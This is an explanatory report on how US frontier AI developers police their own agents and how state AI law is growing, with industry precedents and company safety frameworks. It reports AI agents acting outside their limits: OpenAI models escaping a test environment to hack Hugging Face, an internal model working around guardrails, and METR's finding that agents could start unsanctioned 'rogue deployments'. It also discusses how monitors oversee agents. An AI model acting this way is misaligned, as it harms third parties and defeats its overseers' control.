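# Self-Regulation of Frontier AI Agents and the Growth of State AI Law in the United States

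## What are frontier AI agents, and who sets the rules for them in the United States?

A frontier AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that runs on one of the most capable general-purpose AI models and carries out long tasks largely on its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI develop such agents and use them for their own work. In the United States, these companies largely decide for themselves how to test their agents, confine them during tests and monitor them. No comprehensive federal AI law governs those choices. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, and many states have passed narrower laws on particular uses of AI.

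### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text, and a person has to make any changes it suggests. Suppose a shop's website charges some customers twice. The shop's programmer describes the fault to a chatbot, pastes in the code that seems to cause it, and gets back a suggested correction. The programmer copies the correction into the right file, runs the program, finds that it now fails somewhere else, and pastes the new error message into the chat.

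With an agent, the programmer describes the double charges in one sentence and grants access to the shop's code and servers. The model itself still only produces text. A program wrapped around the model treats some of that text as commands, runs them and feeds the results back, and the model then produces the next command. The agent searches the shop's files for the payment code and writes a small test that places a fake order and reproduces the double charge. It changes a line, runs the test, gets an error and changes a different line. Once the test passes, the agent may log in to the live server with the shop's password, install the corrected version and refund the overcharged customers. The cycle of commands and results can repeat hundreds of times before the programmer looks at the screen again.

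The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by Inside Privacy, describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. A tool is anything the program around the model can operate for it, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Human supervision varies in degree. Some agents stop for approval before a risky step, but those that worry regulators take many steps with little or no human direction at each one.

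These tasks can be long. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, cites a result from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle work of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could then measure. METR (2026) also found that in early 2026, agents inside AI companies completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The agents did best where progress was easy to check, and much worse where the work required strategic judgment or stealth.

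In the term "frontier AI agent", "frontier" describes the model the agent runs on. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers have used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and later rounds of training count towards the total. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to reach the threshold.

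It is a crude measure, because a wasteful developer could cross the line with a mediocre model, and a model below it could still be dangerous. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. For now, the heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train frontier models and take in more than $500 million a year.

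### Why agents are hard to oversee

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face described "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of 20,000 actions would need more than 55 hours. If someone had to read every step before it happened, an agent could work only as fast as that person could read, which would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

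Agents also hold credentials, the passwords and digital keys that a computer system uses to recognise authorised users. An agent can do whatever its credentials permit, including things that nobody had in mind when issuing them. In the shop, the password that lets the agent install a correction might also let it delete the order records. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, published by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, draws on METR's work to report that agents inside AI companies often have permissions comparable to those of human employees. METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of what those agents do.

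Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). No company can assign a person to supervise each of 30,000 agents, so automated monitors do most of the watching, and people review what the monitors flag. How well a company oversees its agents therefore depends heavily on how good its monitors are, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

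Those 30,000 agents are an example of internal use, in which a developer runs a model inside the company before or without releasing it publicly. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Anthropic disclosed the figure in the papers for its stock market listing in October 2026. It did not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and its engineers still direct and review the work. Writing code is also a narrower task than running research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August, under human supervision. Even so, agents are already a routine part of how at least one leading developer builds its next model, and Montoro notes that their work there includes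 automated evaluations and safety audits.

Internal use matters for oversight because customers, journalists and independent researchers can usually test a model and publish what they find only after it is released. A model that only the developer's staff and software can use does not get this outside scrutiny, even though it may be more capable than any model on the market and may have access to the developer's own systems.

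In an updated version of its listing papers, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a sharp acceleration in its own progress only after the fact, because the data it uses to judge its pace arrive with a delay. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the company expects it could soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

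### From company rules to government rules

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces its own safety rules, with no outside body able to compel it. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed to a small example after the July incident, when OpenAI published a more detailed account of what had happened than any rule required. In practice, self-regulation is a matter of degree, and four arrangements show the range from leaving everything to the company to leaving nothing to it.

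At one end, companies set their own rules, usually in a safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company wrote it, decides whether a model has reached one of its thresholds, and can revise it. Anthropic is now considering a revision, which Europa Press describes as an effort to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models.

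Under industry-wide rules, rivals agree on a common standard and sometimes set up a body to apply it, much as the large American film studios rate films by age although no law requires it. Anthropic took a step in this direction in September 2026, when it urged other developers to regularly publish figures, calculated by a shared public method, on how much of their research AI carries out, though the request isn't legally binding.

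Giving outsiders access does not by itself move a company along this scale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust. The companies could not veto the report's publication, but any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the release of its information. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested.

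Company rules that the law makes binding are further along. The developer still writes the framework, but it must have one, publish it and follow it. California took this approach in its 2025 law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable public accountability. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the framework must also say how the company governs the internal use of its frontier models, so the duty applies before a public release.

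*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for this middle course on the grounds that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that rules written too early may lock in methods that do not work. It proposes that developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and that government check their claims. However, developers who choose their own promises can limit their legal exposure by promising little, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the promises must contain.

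Direct government rules are at the far end, with public officials deciding what is safe enough and able to forbid what falls short. For example, a manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Congress has similar proposals pending for frontier models but has enacted none of them. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, lists two from the summer of 2026, one to let federal authorities halt AI models and one to require security audits by federally accredited auditors.

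### The law in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in June, described Congress as stalled and states as moving ahead without it. Three states have laws on frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with a version that also requires an independent auditor to review whether developers comply with their own policies. A much larger body of state law covers narrower matters, such as how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI.

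Older law also still applies. A company whose agent damages someone else's computers may face a lawsuit like any other company. But such a suit usually comes after the harm, and it does not give developers advance rules for testing or confining a model.

A state can set rules for business done within its borders, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer with offices, staff or paying customers in California does business there, and the state can take it to court if it breaks California law. The developer could in theory follow California's rules only in California, but in practice it trains one model for the whole country, so the same testing covers users in every state. Anyone, anywhere can also read a framework posted on a public website. Newsom had this wider reach in mind when he signed SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes his hope of shaping "well-balanced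 AI policies beyond our borders" while there is no comprehensive federal framework.

The Constitution limits this power. Courts can strike down a state law that favours local firms over out-of-state ones, or that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state's own residents. But a law can survive even if it affects other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

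Congress can also override state law by passing a federal law, which lawyers call preemption. The federal law could override all state AI rules, or it could set a national minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place, which is called floor preemption. President Donald Trump has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy, so the state rules may not last in their current form.

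It is unclear whether self-regulation can work for systems that act this fast and with this much access, often before anyone outside the company has seen them. It is also unclear how much of the gap the states have filled, because their main laws on frontier models rely heavily on rules that developers write for themselves.

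## Why might developers be trusted to police their own agents, and why not?

On 29 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, together with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI. The companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, to have an outside auditor assess those controls and to report to a board committee. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also does not name the auditors, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

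Much of the open support for self-regulation comes from the administration and its allies. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the companies' joint commitment with the White House as a path toward a self-regulation standard, though one that leaves other questions open (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

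The heads of three leading developers ask for more than this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start" and wants a federal agency that can block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international forum modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. All three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI had already advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

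Others have little faith in voluntary rules of any kind. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Wheeler takes a similar position in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by Brookings. Few people on any side, then, argue that company rules are enough by themselves. The disagreement is about how much to leave to developers, and those who would leave them a lot point to what developers know, how fast they can move and what they stand to lose.

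### Developers know their systems best

The company that built an agent holds most of the information needed to judge its safety. Thomas (2026) lists training data, training techniques, safety evaluations and capability assessments in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Companies keep some of this information secret, and some of it exists only as know-how among their staff. Even with full access, government agencies would struggle to interpret it, because their rigid hiring and pay make it hard to attract people with the necessary expertise.

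Agents probably widen the gap between what developers and outside inspectors can find out. An engineer at the developer can replay the commands an agent ran, look up which credentials it held, and run the task again with one setting changed. An inspector who arrives a month later and receives a written summary can't do any of this.

However, the developer also sees its own failures first and decides who else hears about them. A regulator cannot ask about an incident it does not know happened. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* that, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said the field would benefit from more outside visibility into AI companies before something goes wrong. A company may also know about a danger and not act on it. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal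 warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is concerned with motive as well as competence, and told the Associated Press that it is crucial to make sure the leading labs' intentions match the public interest.

The best reply is to have government check the developers' work, as Ziosi and co-authors propose, partly to produce evidence for better rules later. Thomas would bring expertise into regulation by lending safety staff from the companies to the committees that write audit rules, and by using industry fees to pay the regulating body's own staff market wages. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have a standards body develop its first tests in consultation with developers and later build its own. It would keep the later tests secret from developers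 so that they couldn't tune their models to pass.

Lawmakers have so far only partly replaced self-regulation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that laws such as California's let companies both write their own commitments and check whether they are meeting them. Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them judge their own results.

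### Companies can change their rules faster than a legislature

A developer can change its testing rules within a day of discovering a new kind of failure. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when an internal model found ways around several guardrails and the company paused its deployment, then built new safeguards. A legislature would have struggled to write a rule for that failure in advance. Thomas gives the older example of rules fitted to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later.

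Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why Anthropic did not ask for stricter laws in 2023 and 2024. The company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. It therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the evidence would help lawmakers write better-targeted laws later.

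However, a company that can strengthen its own rules overnight can also weaken them overnight. Thomas reports that Anthropic dropped a guarantee about the safety of new model releases, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the same pressure, OpenAI cut its testing time before release. A promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep, because that is often when the company is most tempted to cut corners.

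Rules can change quickly even when a company can't change them alone. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe it as an industry-funded body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. According to Thomas, a minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A full rewrite must first go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. An AI body that worked this way could update a test within days, but a developer that wanted to drop the test would have to persuade someone else.

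The argument from speed also weakens as the risks become clearer. Amodei now says that "the risks are clearly here" and wants binding rules, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Waiting for better evidence is risky too, because agents improve within months and could cause harm before a law is in place.

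### Companies have their own reasons to be careful

A business that gives an agent the password to its payment system wants to be confident that the agent will not misuse it, and can switch to a rival's product if that is safer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial case at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." There is some evidence that developers will give up money for caution. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But both decisions followed months of embarrassing disclosures, so public pressure may explain them better than ordinary market incentives do.

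Customers can protect themselves by leaving, but an agent can also harm people who never bought anything from its developer. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Economists call such harm an external cost, because the developer keeps the savings from weaker precautions while third parties bear part of the damage.

Liability is supposed to close that gap by making the developer pay, and it works reasonably well for damage the developer can afford. But if a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, the courts can take everything it has and the victims will still be $900 billion short. Its owners could never lose that $900 billion, so before the accident they had no financial reason to care about it. Thomas makes this point about catastrophes in general, and adds that a court may rule only after irreversible harm has occurred.

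An insurer with money at stake might inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single commercial aircraft, and that the government provides additional coverage above that. Cyber insurers took decades to improve their customers' security, and succeeded mainly by requiring old precautions such as installing software updates. An insurer can probably stop a developer from doing something everyone knows is reckless, but is less likely to know which precaution a new kind of agent needs.

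Defenders of liability respond by proposing to charge developers extra damages for near misses, before a catastrophe has bankrupted anyone. Thomas objects that legislators or judges would then have to define a near miss for technology that keeps changing. Even with a good definition, developers would still face pressure from rivals. Hassabis writes that developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", and he warned of a "race to the bottom" in a talk published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

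### A race between two developers

An example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, shows why careful companies may still cut corners. Two developers are about to release competing agents. Each can test fully or skip some tests to release sooner. The numbers represent how well each company does.

| | B tests fully | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
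| **A skips** | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by testing and 10 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by skipping. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both skip and get 5, although each would have got 8 if both had tested. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or badly informed.

Suppose skipping now always brings a penalty of 3. If B tests, A gets 8 by testing and 7 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing and 2 by skipping. Testing is now better in both cases, so both companies test and get 8. Neither incurs the penalty, and both are better off than without it. A developer could therefore sincerely ask for regulation while cutting its own tests until the regulation arrives.

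Skipping tests gains a company exactly 2 here whatever its rival does, so any certain penalty above 2 would be enough to deter it. An uncertain penalty has to be larger. If the authorities catch only half of all skipped tests, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5 per skipped test, and companies again gain by skipping. If they catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20. For comparison, California's maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which a developer comes under the law's heaviest duties.

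The model counts only the companies' results, so it leaves out damage to the public. It also assumes a single round, but developers release models repeatedly. If B would respond to one skipped test by skipping from then on, A would gain 2 once and lose 3 in every later round. With these numbers, A does better by testing if it values each round more than 40% as much as the one before. This kind of cooperation needs no regulator, but B must be able to see whether A tested. Cooperation also fails if A believes that winning the current round would put it permanently ahead, a belief that talk of self-improving AI encourages.

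Even a developer that runs every test on its list can run them too briefly to find much. Some developers are also in China, and Trump describes a race between the United States and China with no "second place". On that view, a penalty that applies only to American companies gives China the lead. Hassabis would apply his tests to any frontier model on the American market, whatever its country of origin, which would remove some of the disadvantage. As Kahn notes, though, the tests would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own use.

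Rival developers could agree to test their agents. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a shared standards body. Thomas warns that such coordination risks breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and that Congress would have to provide protection. An agreement would also need a way to deal with members that break it, which other industries have tried with mixed results.

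### What happened when other industries policed themselves

The American nuclear industry offers the most encouraging precedent. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt every company that ran a reactor, including those with good records. By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of the institute based on interviews and documents, takes its title from the companies' belief that one more serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

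The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected and graded each plant with teams that included staff from other companies' plants. It kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president reviewed them in front of all the chief executives. Rees found that this embarrassment influenced the executives because they cared what their peers thought and could not easily dismiss criticism from people who ran reactors themselves.

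INPO's oversight did not always work. It warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant for years, with little result. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on having a federal regulator behind it.

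Rees wrote the history of one industry and had no comparison group. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so Rees could not isolate INPO's share of the improvement. Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Most were local monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania could teach a company in Georgia how to run a safer plant without losing customers to it.

The chemical industry had no comparable enforcement. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. In the programme's early years, no outside body checked whether members kept this promise, and the association did not expel companies that broke it.

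Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic-release reports that American plants must file with the government, covering about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each release by how poisonous the chemical was and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

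Toxic releases are only one of the things the codes covered, and companies chose whether to join, so something else about the members could explain part of the difference. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a method meant to correct for that choice and reached a similar result in 2013, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The programme's good reputation probably protected careless members as well as careful ones, which would explain the increase.

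The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the checking in aircraft certification to employees of the manufacturers. Boeing employees approved parts of the company's own designs on the government's behalf, because Boeing had the expertise and the FAA did not have enough engineers.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In its final report in 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the company did not give the FAA the test result. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of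 respondents who did work delegated by the FAA reported undue pressure.

Congress then gave the FAA more control over who does the delegated work. Many safe aircraft went through a similar process, so an investigation of a disaster is a poor guide to how delegation usually goes. Still, the FAA had every legal power it needed to stop Boeing's plane, but it lacked a test result that the company had held for years.

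FINRA, the model Hassabis prefers, has had problems. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. Kahn also cites a consulting firm, SLCG, which examined FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA gave no firm the label, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it is not neutral. Thomas answers that the SEC has repeatedly compared this model with the alternatives and preferred it. He adds that an AI body would oversee perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA, though each AI member would have far more political influence.

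### Company rules with a regulator behind them

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a regulator, which can send them back if they are too weak. Once the regulator approves the rules, breaking them is against the law. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the regulator checks that they do it properly.

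The regulator responds to a violation in steps. It starts with persuasion, moves to warnings and fines if the company does not cooperate, and can finally suspend or revoke the company's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite expect most cases to end in the early steps, because both sides know what the regulator could do next. To keep the regulator from growing too close to the industry, they would also give public interest groups access to the same information and let them take part in the negotiations.

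The current proposals differ mainly in how much government compulsion they include. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model from the first day, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would share a model up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests would become a condition of sale once the tests had proved reliable. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs research at the nonprofit LawZero, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation programmes for business, draws a related distinction in the title of its article, *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026).

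OpenAI has also published a regulatory framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework covers overriding state law in far more detail than measuring risk, setting thresholds or building the bodies to do the assessments. A regulator that cannot measure risk will struggle to reject a weak company rule.

Critics in The Next Web's report warn that strict regulation may end up protecting the largest developers, the companies it was meant to restrain, because they can afford lawyers and certification while startups cannot. Thomas thinks this matters less at the frontier, where training a model already costs billions of dollars. That seems right as long as the rules apply only to the frontier.

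### Four conditions for self-regulation to work

The industry cases went wrong at different points, so they show more exactly what a developer's rules need for outsiders to rely on them.

To police itself, a developer has to detect its own failures, because even an honest company can't fix or report an event it missed. In the nuclear power industry, INPO's visiting inspectors caught problems that a plant's own managers had grown used to. Developers of AI agents need monitors that detect when a model has left its test environment.

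A developer also has to act on what it finds, even when that costs money or causes delay. Boeing had the simulator result but kept its assumption about pilots. The two-developer example suggests that developers will often abandon their good intentions if a rival is about to release first. Delaying a launch or withdrawing a model is therefore better evidence that a developer will police its own agents than publishing a principle is.

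Outsiders must be able to check both. Responsible Care members could claim to follow the codes without anyone inspecting them, and the FAA did not see the test that mattered. Outside checkers need access to the underlying records and to the staff who made the decisions, because a company chooses what goes into its own summary. They also need to be able to report bad news without losing the work.

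Finally, someone must be able to penalise developers that break their promises. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and INPO's experience suggests that peer pressure can have some effect, but it wasn't enough at Peach Bottom, where the regulator had to issue an order. The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh what a developer gains by rushing, given the chance that it won't be caught. Fines may be too small to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An order suspending a model would remove the lead the company gained by cutting corners, and both Amodei and Thomas want a public authority to have the power to issue one.

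## What have the developers promised, and have they kept to it?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, using an idea that METR had put forward that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and other companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. A company that kept that promise might have to stop work while its rivals carried on. Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened their own versions of the promise.

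### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists mainly of conditional promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the idea with METR, says these typically state that training a model with a certain capability is unsafe unless certain safeguards are in place. The hope was that a company with such a rule would hurry to build the safeguards to avoid having to hold back its next model.

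The developer begins by naming a danger. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both track the danger that AI will take over so much AI research that models improve faster than anyone can check them.

Next, the developer sets the level of capability at which the danger becomes serious. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches this level if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the speed of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubled progress would be 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets its highest level for the same danger at a fivefold speed-up over 2024 that lasts several months. The two companies could therefore agree on all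 the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it had reached the serious level.

The developer then tests the model. For biological weapons, it can give planning tasks to people with basic scientific training, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. Research speed is harder to test because the company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. Anthropic revised its threshold for research speed in April 2026 and again in July. In the July revision, it decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it sped up research while other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

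If a model reaches the level, the developer applies safeguards. Safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. To guard against runaway research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

Senior staff review the test results and safeguards, then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or wait. Afterwards, the developer should record any exceptions, such as a filter that somebody switched off. Anthropic has promised to do this in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

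### Who decides, and what the rules cover

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The decision needs the approval of the board and the Trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already just as risky.

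Anthropic's Risk Reports must also cover some models that customers cannot use, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that, under this rule, Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer.

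OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to major agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 text, praises the framework's attention to misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) inside the company. But it objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices meet California and European law, and called the older framework the foundation of its approach.

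Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough to use. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal body must approve the safety case before Google can deploy the model broadly. In September 2025, Google announced that it would extend these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Google (2026) names DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment.

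Meta's first framework, from 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* adds loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 probably has the weakest test. For loss of control, xAI relied on a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure, and a model could pass even if it lied in just under half of the cases.

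| Framework | Agents and internal use | Who is responsible | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Covers major internal agents that advance the frontier | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
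| Google, April 2026 | Reviews cover some large-scale internal use | An internal governance body | Google |
| Meta, April 2026 | Tracks loss of control | Senior managers, under the 2025 version | Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | Honesty benchmark before deployment | A "risk owner" on the staff for each danger | xAI |

None of these companies needs outside permission to release a model or rewrite its framework. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they can still lower their own standards.

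### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic said it had promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The promise did not depend on what other developers did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version and took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

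Anthropic's stated reason is the race described earlier. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, which means it gave up the promise before keeping it had led to any such loss.

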